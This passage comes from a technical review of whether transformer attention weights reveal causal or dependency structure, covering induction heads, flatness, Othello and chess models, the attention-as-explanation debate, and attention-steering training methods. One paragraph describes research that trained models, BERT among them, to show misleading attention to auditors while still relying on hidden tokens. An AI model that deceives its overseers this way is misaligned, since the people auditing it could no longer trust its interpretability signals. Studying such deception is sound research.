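*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does prove convergence for several parents, but with a different training objective. Ordinary mutual information can lead several heads to the same parent, a failure the paper calls head collapse. The new objective assigns each head a different kind of dependence between parent and child, and it requires that kind to differ from parent to parent. Under one version of this objective, the attention weights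 converge to the true graph. The model outputs only its attention tables and predicts no tokens, so this guarantee for training designed to find a graph does not extend to the next-token loss.

### Copying by position or by content

The attention pattern that training favours can also depend on the data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a trigger token occurs twice. The model has to predict that the token after the first trigger, called the output token, will also follow the second. In each training sequence, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another $\ell$ come between the first output token and the second trigger.

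A model can solve this by content, using an induction head, which attends to the token that came after the same trigger. It can also solve it by position, because the answer is always at the middle of the sequence. Both methods reach 100% accuracy in training, and in their ideal forms both attend from the last trigger to the same token, so they can't be told apart from the attention row at that point. They give different results only when the two gaps differ, and then the positional method fails.

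Kawata and colleagues analyse a one-layer model after one large gradient step on its value matrix and one on its query–key matrix. Its input vectors include the previous token, which a normal transformer would need another layer to fetch. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of gap $\ell$, the outcome depends on

$$R_{\text{gap}}=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A positional rule for one gap gains strength only from sequences with that gap, which contribute $q_\ell/\ell$. The rule for a trigger gains strength from all gaps, but that signal is split among the triggers. With $N$ triggers, the model therefore learns to copy by content if $R_{\text{gap}}$ is below some multiple of $1/N$, and it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps if $R_{\text{gap}}$ is above a larger multiple. $R_{\text{gap}}$ is 1 if the gap is always 5, 0.17 if gaps from 5 to 14 are equally likely,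 and 0.08 if gaps from 5 to 54 are equally likely. Kawata and colleagues also observed this kind of transition under ordinary training.

So training has no general tendency towards the solution that a human would call structural. When the data are uniform, training finds the shortcut, which is correct for those data.

### Choosing a structure in context

The tasks above use one fixed graph or one fixed rule, but the Intel group's method assumes that the graph can differ between sequences. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, trained transformers on a task where the graph does differ. Each sequence has a lag $k$, drawn from a set such as {1, 2, 3}, and every token depends on the token $k$ places earlier. The transition table is the same for every sequence. To predict the next token, the model has to infer the lag from the sequence so far and then use the token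 $k$ places before the one it is predicting.

D'Angelo and colleagues constructed a solution with three attention layers. In the first, each position attends to the candidate parents in proportion to the probability each would give the token there. If the tokens one, two and three places back would give it probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, those are their attention weights, whichever of them is the true parent. The second layer collects these weights from the whole text. In the third, the last position attends to the token at the lag with the highest average weight. They call this a selective induction head.

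They then trained three-layer models on sequences of 128 tokens, each with five possible values. The trained models predicted about as well as the construction and a maximum-likelihood estimate of the lag. Attention in the first and third layers was nearly identical to the construction's, both in the simplified architecture and in a standard one with learned embeddings. This is the best evidence so far that attention can come to represent a structure that changes from text to text, without anyone fixing the pattern in advance.

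The second layer, however, learned a somewhat different pattern with comparable performance. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that this happened because the evidence can be collected in several valid ways. When they allowed only one head in that layer, trained models did better than the single-head construction by a method the researchers could not interpret, although the attention in some other layers was readable.

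Even a layer whose attention encodes the structure can be misinterpreted. When each token depends on the one before it (lag 1), the third layer predicts the next token by attending to the current one, so every position attends to itself and the attention matrix approaches the identity. Applying the Intel group's method to that matrix gives the wrong result that all tokens are independent.

### Flat minima

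A more general theory is that training favours flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from the minimum. A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models with almost the same loss on masked tokens, the training task of BERT. They measured flatness and the accuracy of each model on a further task:

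| Training data and method | Loss | Accuracy on a further task | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial grammar, standard | 3.204 | 55.7% | 8.0 |
| artificial grammar, adversarial | 3.206 | 50.2% | 19.3 |
| books, standard | 1.85 | 62.9% | 24.6 |
| books, no dropout or weight decay | 1.85 | 60.2% | 34.9 |

The adversarial method adds an objective that damages performance on further tasks but leaves the loss almost unchanged. Models trained on the grammar and on the books were tested on different further tasks, so only rows with the same data are comparable. In both pairs, the flatter model did better on the further tasks. Larger models and models trained for longer also tended to be flatter and more accurate at nearly the same loss.

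These results confirm, for masked models, that loss does not determine what a network has learned internally. Liu and colleagues also prove that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch, drifts towards flatter minimisers. In a context where "tea" follows three times in four, some examples push even a perfect model towards "tea" and others push it towards "coffee". These pushes cancel on average, but they keep the weights jittering around the set of minimisers. The jitter is larger in directions where the loss curves more sharply, and overall it slowly moves the weights towards a smaller trace.

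The theorem holds in the limit of very small learning rates, when training starts from a model already at the minimum and the minimisers form a smooth connected surface.

Training can behave differently when every step uses all the data. The largest curvature then grows until it reaches a limit set by the learning rate, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), which calls the relation between flatness and generalisation subtle.

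It is doubtful that flatness favours informative attention at all. Liu and colleagues prove that for a one-layer model trained on balanced brackets, the flattest minimiser learns the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets, a feature that transfers to another task. They compare it with a solution that memorises the answers using random features. But both solutions attend evenly to all the brackets and differ only in the computation after attention.

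A small calculation for the idle last layer of the previous sections supports the same conclusion. If the output matrix $H$ is zero, the head's attention affects the Hessian only through the gradient for $H$, and its contribution to the trace is proportional to the squared length of the head's mixed value vector, $\lVert\sum_j a_jv_j\rVert^2$. If the value vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, this squared length equals $\sum_j a_j^2$, which is 1 when all the attention goes to one token and $1/n$ when the head attends evenly to $n$ tokens. With those value vectors held fixed, even attention is the flattest choice, whatever the text.

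Flatness can also change while attention stays the same. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves every attention score unchanged but alters the second derivatives of the loss. For related reasons, *Flatness After All?* (2025) cites a proof that deep networks can generalise well at any flatness, and *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) warns that one popular measure can change substantially while the classifier stays the same.

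### The Othello and chess experiments

Rohekar and colleagues tested their claim on two existing models, one for Othello and one for chess, that had learned to predict moves from records of real games. Li and colleagues had trained the Othello model on about 132,000 games, and Toshniwal and colleagues had trained the chess model on about 2.9 million. Neither model was given the rules or any information about the board.

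The tests measured how often a model continued a sequence of random legal moves with another legal move. They used 1,000 sequences per game (10,000 for chess sequences of up to 15 moves). Random sequences differ from the training games, in which people played to win, so a model can't rely only on familiar openings. The Othello model chose a legal move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. The group concentrated on Othello sequences of 10 to 30 moves, where accuracy was below average.

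In both games, accuracy rose with the confidence score $R$, averaged over the heads of the last layer for each sequence. $R$ is the entropy of the p-values at or above 0.01 minus the entropy of those below 0.01, and a high value is meant to indicate a clear structure.

To find out which tests mattered, the group compared the average score before legal moves with that before illegal ones. The table gives the sequence lengths at which the difference was statistically significant, out of the lengths 15, 17, 20, 22, 25 and 30:

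| Tests used for the score | Lengths with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| no other token held fixed | 20 |
| exactly one token held fixed | 17 |
| both of these | 17, 20 |
| all tests needed to build the graph | 15, 17, 20, 22 |

Rohekar and colleagues describe the first row as relying on raw attention, and conclude that the conditional tests add something. The pattern is suggestive, but they do not report a direct test of whether the last row separates the moves better than the first. Such a test is needed because a significant result in one row and a non-significant one in another can differ by very little. The groups are also uneven in size, since about 120 of the 1,000 continuations were illegal after 15 moves.

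The last experiment removed attention heads. Each of the 8 heads had a score for each of 1,000 sequences, giving 8,000 scores. The group removed the heads with the lowest 10% of scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, measuring accuracy each time without retraining. They then repeated the process starting with the highest scores. Accuracy stayed higher when the low-scoring heads were removed first. Removing heads changes the model instead of only observing it, so this result could be stronger evidence than the correlation.

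However, they ranked all 8,000 scores together, so some sequences lost more heads than others. Suppose that all heads score high in half the sequences, where the model plays legally 95% of the time, and low in the other half, where it plays legally 85% of the time. Suppose also that accuracy falls to 10% in sequences that lose all their heads. Removing the heads with the lower half of the scores then leaves an overall accuracy of 52.5%, and removing those with the upper half leaves 47.5%. The low-scoring heads appear less important, although every head within a sequence is equally important. Ranking the heads separately for each sequence would avoid this problem. They also did not compare their results with removing heads at random or by the size of their output.

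Several other things could produce the correlation between $R$ and legal moves:

- Some positions have more legal moves than others. Of 60 squares, a random guess is legal 20% of the time if 12 are legal and 10% of the time if 6 are, and the kind of position may also affect attention.
- Some random sequences resemble real games more than others do. The group showed that the test sequences differ from the training games overall, but did not compare familiar and unfamiliar sequences with each other.
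- $R$ may reflect how focused attention is, or how many tests the algorithm ran. If one estimates entropy by sorting p-values into ten bins, for example, three p-values can give at most 1.10 nats, while a large number can give 2.30.
- The model may simply be more certain in some positions. Rohekar and colleagues do not compare $R$ with the probability the model gives to its chosen move, which might predict legality just as well.

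Their conclusion that the model generally fails to play legally when confidence is low is also too strong. After 15 moves, even if all the illegal moves were in the lowest-scoring half of the sequences, the model would still play legally in 76% of that half.

Above all, the experiments use one trained model per game. They show a correlation across sequences within each model, but to learn what training favours, we would have to compare models that predict equally well and attend differently. Suppose we added a last layer to the Othello model that attends evenly and contributes nothing to the output. The model's moves would all stay the same, but its last-layer attention would be identical for every sequence of a given length. So would $R$, which could then no longer separate legal moves from illegal ones. It would take many training runs to find out whether ordinary training ever produces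 such models for Othello or chess, and how often.

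## Checking a causal reading of attention, and training attention to support one

People who interpret attention usually have one trained model and want to know what a particular weight shows. That depends on what they want to conclude from it.

### Four claims

Suppose a model is reading a film review and one of its heads gives most of its weight to "waste". Someone might cite that weight as evidence for any of these claims:

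1. The head reads from "waste".
2. The model's prediction depends on "waste".
3. In film reviews, the next word is statistically dependent on "waste".
4. The writer chose the next word because of "waste".

Claim 1 is about the inside of the model, so supporting it requires the weight, the value vector it multiplies, and some assurance that quite different weights would not give the same output. Above the first layer, the vector that the head reads at the position of "waste" already contains information from other words. Claim 2 requires changing the word and measuring the prediction. Claim 3 requires many texts, or a model whose predictions are known to fit them well. Claim 4 requires an experiment on whatever produced the text, or assumptions that can replace one, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

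No claim on this list implies the next. A head can read from a word and contribute nothing to the prediction. An overfitted model's prediction can depend on a word that is independent of the next word in the data. Two words can be dependent because they share a topic, even if neither influenced the other. The reverse inferences also fail. For example, a prediction can depend on "waste" even if this head ignores it, because another head has already copied it elsewhere.

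### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about the first two claims in 2019 and 2020, mostly using older networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions and keep a state vector $h_t$ at every word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the classifier computes its prediction from the average:

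$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t a_th_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t a_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big).$$

For one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a large attention weight and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006.

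This is easy because, under the formula, keeping a binary classifier's prediction fixed imposes only one equation on the weights. An average review in this dataset has 179 tokens, so its weights have 178 degrees of freedom, and 177 remain after that equation is satisfied. The state at "was" can also hold information about "waste", because the LSTM has read the whole review by then.

Jain and Wallace also compared attention with two measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no association) was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for leaving words out. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This fits the explanation that attention is harder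 to interpret once the vectors mix information from several words.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an alternative explanation should come from a trained model that attends differently on all texts. They added that attention might provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

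Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Making the attention weights uniform barely reduced performance on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets. They then trained eight models from different random starts. Attention was surprisingly stable across these models on short film-review sentences (SST). On hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis, it varied so much between random starts that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights looked less remarkable.

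Finally, they trained an adversary to match the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. To compare the two sets of weights, they used each to guide a simple network that sees one word at a time and cannot choose its own weights. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, even attention | Simple network, even weights | Simple network, original LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
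|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every dataset, so they carry some information about which words matter. On the two film-review datasets, the adversary's weights were worse than uniform weights. But on the anaemia dataset, the adversary, itself a trained model, produced different weights that were just as useful as the original ones.

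*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the adversary has to reproduce the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which pushes it towards similar patterns and attention. It also points out that when the adversary's attention differs, we can't tell whether it is misleading or a second valid explanation unless we know which explanations are plausible for the data.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models, including BERT, to keep their attention away from a chosen set of "impermissible" tokens while still using those tokens to make predictions. The models actually compute these misleading weights, which meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand for a trained model. The result shows that training can produce misleading weights when someone wants to deceive an auditor, but not how often ordinary training does so.

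The task also affects how freely attention can vary. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the adversary failed to produce different attention on either task. A model that has to find an answer at a particular place in a text has less freedom in where it attends than one that only has to label a review, as the retrieval experiments of Dong and colleagues also suggest.

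Both sides were largely right. Different attention weights can give the same prediction, but finding such weights for one text does not show that another model would use them. Researchers still cite the 2019 results as a reason to avoid raw attention in deep transformers, as Wang and colleagues do when they choose gradients instead. None of these experiments tested whether attention reveals dependence in the data or causation among words.

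### Bounding the weights and the graph

A first check on a single head is to ask how far each weight could move without changing the head's output. For a row $a$ and the matrix $T$ of value vectors multiplied by the output matrix, one solves

$$\min\text{ or }\max\; a'_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad a'T=aT,\quad \sum_k a'_k=1,\quad a'_k\ge0.$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. A row of $n$ weights needs $2n$ of them, one for each end of each range. For the earlier three-token example, with values 1, 2 and 3 and the row (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), the ranges are:

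| Weight on | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| token 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| token 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| token 3 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Every row with this output gives token 3 at least a quarter of the attention. The output does not establish that the head reads from token 1, since a weight of almost zero would do as well, and the same is true of token 2. (It must read from at least one of them, because token 3 can have at most 0.625.)

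If every range is a single point, the head's output determines its weights, and the null-space objection no longer applies. A wide range is weaker evidence, because the head's queries and keys may be unable to produce some of the rows. The check also applies only to the trained model it was run on.

One can run the programme for all the heads of a layer together, keeping only their summed output fixed. In BERT this often adds nothing. Each layer has 12 heads with outputs of length 64, which together have 768 coordinates, as many as the residual stream. If the combined output matrix is invertible, the layer's output therefore determines the output of each head. But if two heads write to overlapping directions, the joint programme can find changes in one head that cancel changes in the other, which the separate programmes miss.

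The next step is to recompute the causal graph across the range. In the example, the rows with the same output are $(0.25+t,\;0.25-2t,\;0.5+t)$, and Rohekar and colleagues' formula gives token 1 a direct effect on token 3 of

$$G_{31}=\frac{3t}{0.5+t}.$$

This runs from −3 to 0.6 as $t$ goes from −0.25 to 0.125, and the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 runs from −0.90 to 0.39. The output therefore doesn't determine whether this link exists or what sign it has. In longer texts, the graph depends on many weights at once, so one would sample rows at random from the allowed set and count how often each link appears. Sampling can reveal unstable links, but a link that appears in every sample could still be absent for allowed rows that weren't sampled.

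Nor is a stable link necessarily something the model learned. Between neighbouring tokens there is no room for an indirect path, so the formula reduces to

$$G_{i,i-1}=\frac{A_{i,i-1}}{A_{ii}},$$

which is positive for every softmax attention matrix. The coefficient will keep its sign across the whole range, and it would do the same in a model with random weights. It is therefore worth running the same procedure on an untrained model, to see which links come from the method itself.

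### Changing the model and the text

Retraining the model from different random initializations tests whether a graph is an accident of one run. The runs should reach nearly the same loss, and one should compare the graphs themselves, because similar heat maps can give different graphs. If a link disappears in half of the runs, the model can reach that loss without it. If the link appears in all of them, the architecture may still be responsible. Attention sinks, for example, recur across runs, as did the nearly even first-layer attention in the bracket experiments of Wen et al.

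Input-output sensitivity, which measures how much the prediction changes when one token's embedding changes slightly, is a better test of whether a prediction depends on a token, because it includes every path through the network if the attention weights are allowed to change too. Jain and Wallace held those weights fixed when they took gradients, which leaves out any influence a word has by drawing attention away from other words. In a transformer head, for example, a small change to a token's embedding might alter its key but not its value vector. This would shift attention and could change the head's output at later positions, but a gradient computed with fixed attention weights would miss that effect. Jain and Wallace also measured how predictions changed when they left words out, and that test does not have this limitation.

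Averaging over many predictions can hide how consistent a sensitivity is. Wang and colleagues ranked the candidate causes in their time series separately for each sample. True causes tended to rank higher on average and vary less in rank, so the variation can help identify the most reliable links.

For text, where small changes to an embedding can mislead, a more direct test is to replace the word and measure the change in the prediction, for example by

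$$\tfrac12\sum_y\big|q(y\mid c)-q(y\mid c')\big|,$$

where $c'$ is the context with the replacement. This is 0 if the prediction stays the same and 1 if the model moves all its probability to other tokens. The replacement should leave a sentence that somebody might write, because training hardly constrains what a model does with other sentences.

If nothing changes, the prediction does not depend on that replacement in that context, but the words may still be dependent in the data. If a model takes the gender of *blanca* from *casa*, changing *la* will not affect its prediction, even though the article and the adjective agree in gender in almost every Spanish text. Replacing words in pairs can expose some cases where two words carry the same information.

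Activation patching tests a particular head by running the model on two texts that differ in a word, copying the head's output from the first run into the second, and measuring how far the second run's prediction moves towards the first's. A large movement shows that the head's output carries information about the difference and that later layers use it. A small movement is harder to interpret, because a second head may carry the same information. Patching both heads together can check for this.

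All these experiments change the model or its input, so they can't show whether one word depends on another in the texts themselves. Testing that requires unseen texts in which the words vary. One can then check whether knowing the earlier word improves prediction of the later one when the rest of the context is already known.

To test for causation in how text is written, one could give people the start of a sentence, randomly vary one of its words, and compare the continuations they write. Because the word is chosen at random, a difference would show that it influenced the later words, at least in that setting. For time series, Wang and colleagues tried a statistical substitute, passing their transformer's graph to a discovery method that allows for hidden common causes. When such causes were present, the resulting graph was substantially more accurate. That method still needs well-defined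 variables, which ordinary text lacks.

### Training attention towards labelled causes

If the next-token loss doesn't determine the attention weights, adding a term to the loss can restrict them. *CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds such a term in a method called Causal Attention Tuning. People label the causes in a few examples by hand, and a language model uses these examples to label the rest. In a problem about a person 659 feet into a cave that is 762 feet deep, the labelled causes of the answer, 103, include "659 feet" and "762 feet".

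The method then averages the attention matrices of all layers and heads. In row $i$ of the average, let $C_i$ be the mean weight on the labelled causes of the next token, and $N_i$ the mean weight on all other visible tokens. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{next}}+\gamma\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;\alpha-\frac{C_i}{N_i}\Big).$$

The factor $\gamma$ shrinks with every pass through the data, and $\alpha$ is usually between 0.05 and 0.35. Row $i$ corresponds to the token it predicts, so the labels account for the one-position shift that causes problems for the Intel group's method.

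Han and colleagues tested this on a game in which the model predicts a person's cancer risk from a list of numbers. The true rule is

$$\text{score}=1.2\times\text{smoking}+0.7\times\text{weight}-\text{exercise},$$

and the risk is high if the score is at least 7.2. In training, the value for yellow fingers is always 1.5 times that for smoking, rounded down, and clothing size equals weight. The model can therefore use either number in each pair, as in the earlier example of a token that repeats another. A second test set breaks these links, so only a model that uses the true causes will do well on it. Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows on that set:

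| Training examples | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.25% | 64.50% | 88.25% |
| Causal Attention Tuning | 89.00% | 90.50% | 89.25% |

The paper highlights the gain of 26 points in the middle column. But ordinary fine-tuning did much better with both half and twice as much data than it did here, and all the experiments use a single random seed, so that run may have gone badly. The results across all 20 comparisons are more convincing. They cover three models, four versions of the game and two kinds of fine-tuning (only one for Llama), and the method did better in 18 and tied in two. The average gain was 7.56 points on the game, but only 1.56 on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

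These results show that labels can steer a model away from a misleading cue, but the labels don't make its attention unique. The extra term is zero whenever the ratio $C_i/N_i$ is at least $\alpha$, so it doesn't favour one such ratio over another. In the three-token example, with token 1 as the labelled cause and $\alpha=0.3$, the weight on token 1 can lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.375, whereas without the term it could be as low as 0. The direct effect of token 1 on token 3 can still be anywhere from −0.94 to 0.6.

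With an attention sink, the term may not favour the labelled tokens. Suppose the first token in a 100-token text receives 60% of the average attention and the other 99 share the rest equally. If three of those 99 are labelled, the ratio is 0.40, which satisfies a threshold of 0.3 even though the labelled tokens get no more attention than the unlabelled ones around them.

Averaging over heads constrains attention even less. In a model with 144 heads, one head that gives all its attention to a labelled token brings the ratio to 0.69 in a text of 100 tokens, even if the other 143 give it none. Those 143 heads can pass information from a misleading cue into the residual stream, while the head that attends to the labelled token may write nothing that later layers use. Only the next-token loss would discourage this, and on the training data that loss is the same whether the model relies on smoking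 or on yellow fingers.

The word "causal" also comes from the labels. In the cave problem, they mark the numbers needed to calculate the answer, which is sensible for arithmetic. High attention to those numbers after training shows that the added term worked as intended, and citing that attention as a discovery about causes would be circular. Han and colleagues warn that someone could use false labels to build a bias into a model.

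### Weighting attention by its values

Several of the same researchers applied the idea to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens in a flexible order. In these models, every position can attend to every other, including later ones. In *C2DLM* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model extracts the main concepts from worked solutions and marks which led to which. Training then encourages attention along the marked links, penalises attention in the opposite direction and treats all other attention as neutral.

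Their measure of attention includes the size of the value vectors, which should reduce the effect of attention sinks. For $H$ heads, it is

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac1H\sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\lVert v^{(h)}_j\rVert.$$

(The paper's formula has $v_i$ where this one has $v_j$. That is probably a slip, since $v_j$ is the vector that the weight $A_{ij}$ multiplies.) Let $\bar A_1$ and $\bar A_0$ be the means over the encouraged and neutral entries of a row. The extra loss for that row is

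$$-\frac{\bar A_1}{\bar A_1+\bar A_0}\;\text{ if }\;\frac{\bar A_1}{\bar A_0}<\alpha\;\text{ (otherwise 0)},\quad\text{plus}\quad\lambda\sum_{j\text{ penalised}}\tilde A_{ij}^2.$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is 3 or 5, so this demands much more than the earlier method did.

On 4×4 Sudoku with 200 training puzzles, the added loss raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 77.05% to 87.89%. With 5,000 puzzles, the gain was only 0.83 points, which suggests that the labels mainly make up for a lack of data. On a synthetic task with written reasoning steps, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 50.6%. But the same base model reached 57.6% when trained to answer without steps, so the added loss recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training the model to write them.

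On six broader tests, the average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.31 percentage points. The largest gain, 3.64 points, was on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The percentages are consistent with a test of 220 questions, in which case the gain amounts to eight more correct answers.

The most informative result for interpreting attention comes from leaving out the value vectors. On three of the tests, the full method averaged 65.93%, compared with 63.98% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the method used raw attention weights without the value vectors, its average fell to 61.33%. Pushing raw weights towards the labels was therefore worse than ordinary fine-tuning, as one might expect if large weights often have little effect on a head's output.

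Including the values does not solve every problem. A head can give a labelled token a long value vector in a direction that its output matrix maps to zero, or two heads can write contributions that cancel. Information can also pass between two tokens whose link is penalised by going through a neutral token. The labels were also imperfect. In a manual check of 50 examples, two produced no graph, and the rest were about 93% accurate.

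### One graph for every layer

Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, build the graph into the network and learn it without labels. The method is for time series. Each token represents the recent history of one variable, so a row of the attention matrix has one entry per variable. A learned gate $B_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 controls how much variable $i$ can take from variable $j$, and every layer and head uses the same gates. If $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary score, the attention weight is proportional to

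$$e^{s_{ij}}\,(B_{ij}+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny positive number. For $N$ variables, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}B_{ij}.$$

The first part rewards links that improve prediction, and the second penalizes every link between different variables. The gates then serve directly as scores for the causal graph. Sparse post-training, described earlier, also closes connections with little increase in loss, but the pattern of connections can differ between heads and between texts.

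On a standard set of simulated linear series, the gates ranked every true link above every false one. They did much worse on gene networks with only 21 time steps, where the main version's AUROC was between 0.557 and 0.703. Results also depended on the prediction loss. In one benchmark, the links between variables affected only the variance of the next value, not its average. Squared error gave an AUROC of 0.521 there, hardly better than chance, while a loss that also required the model to predict the variance gave 1.000.

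Sharing the gates seems important. When Muhammad and colleagues let each layer learn its own gates and averaged them afterwards, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.66 on series modelled on real recordings, and from 0.99 to 0.77 on the benchmark with variance links. One plausible reason is that layers with separate gates can split the computation in different ways, so the average of their gates no longer corresponds to a single graph.

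A unique smallest graph preserves the full predictive distribution if no variable is an exact function of others, there are no hidden common causes and no effects within a time step, and the process is stationary with limited memory. For this graph to be causal, faithfulness must hold as well. Even then, the training loss does not determine the gates as firmly as the theory suggests. Since the attention weight depends on the product of $e^{s_{ij}}$ and the gate, a network can halve all the gates between different variables and add $\log 2$ to the corresponding scores. This halves the penalty and leaves the attention and predictions practically unchanged. If the queries and keys are flexible enough, the total loss would therefore be lowest with tiny gates, even on true links. In the trained models, gates averaged about 0.5 on true links and 0.16 to 0.21 on false ones, so finite training evidently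 stops well short of that point.

Within a single layer, the residual stream cannot bypass the gates, because each variable has its own vector and only attention mixes them. With two layers, information from variable $j$ can reach $i$ through a third variable even when the direct gate is closed. To test whether training would favor such indirect routes, Muhammad and colleagues removed true links from simulated weather-like series and retrained the network, which could then use only indirect routes. The squared error rose by 0.004 to 0.055, while the penalty fell by 0.002. Training should therefore keep the direct links, although the smallest rise in error was only twice the drop in penalty. Recovery also remained nearly perfect in networks of up to 20 layers, but each depth was tested with only one seed.

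Hidden causes remain a problem. When an unobserved variable influenced four of the ten observed variables, the AUROC on linear series fell from 1.00 to about 0.80, and false links among those four scored higher than other false links. On the weather-like series, the hidden variable made almost no difference.

Because all sequences share a single graph, the method also can't produce a separate graph for each sequence, which is what Rohekar and colleagues wanted from attention. When a link was active in only the second half of a series, its gate still reached 82–95% of the average for permanent links. The method returned roughly the union of the graphs for the two halves, without showing when each applied.
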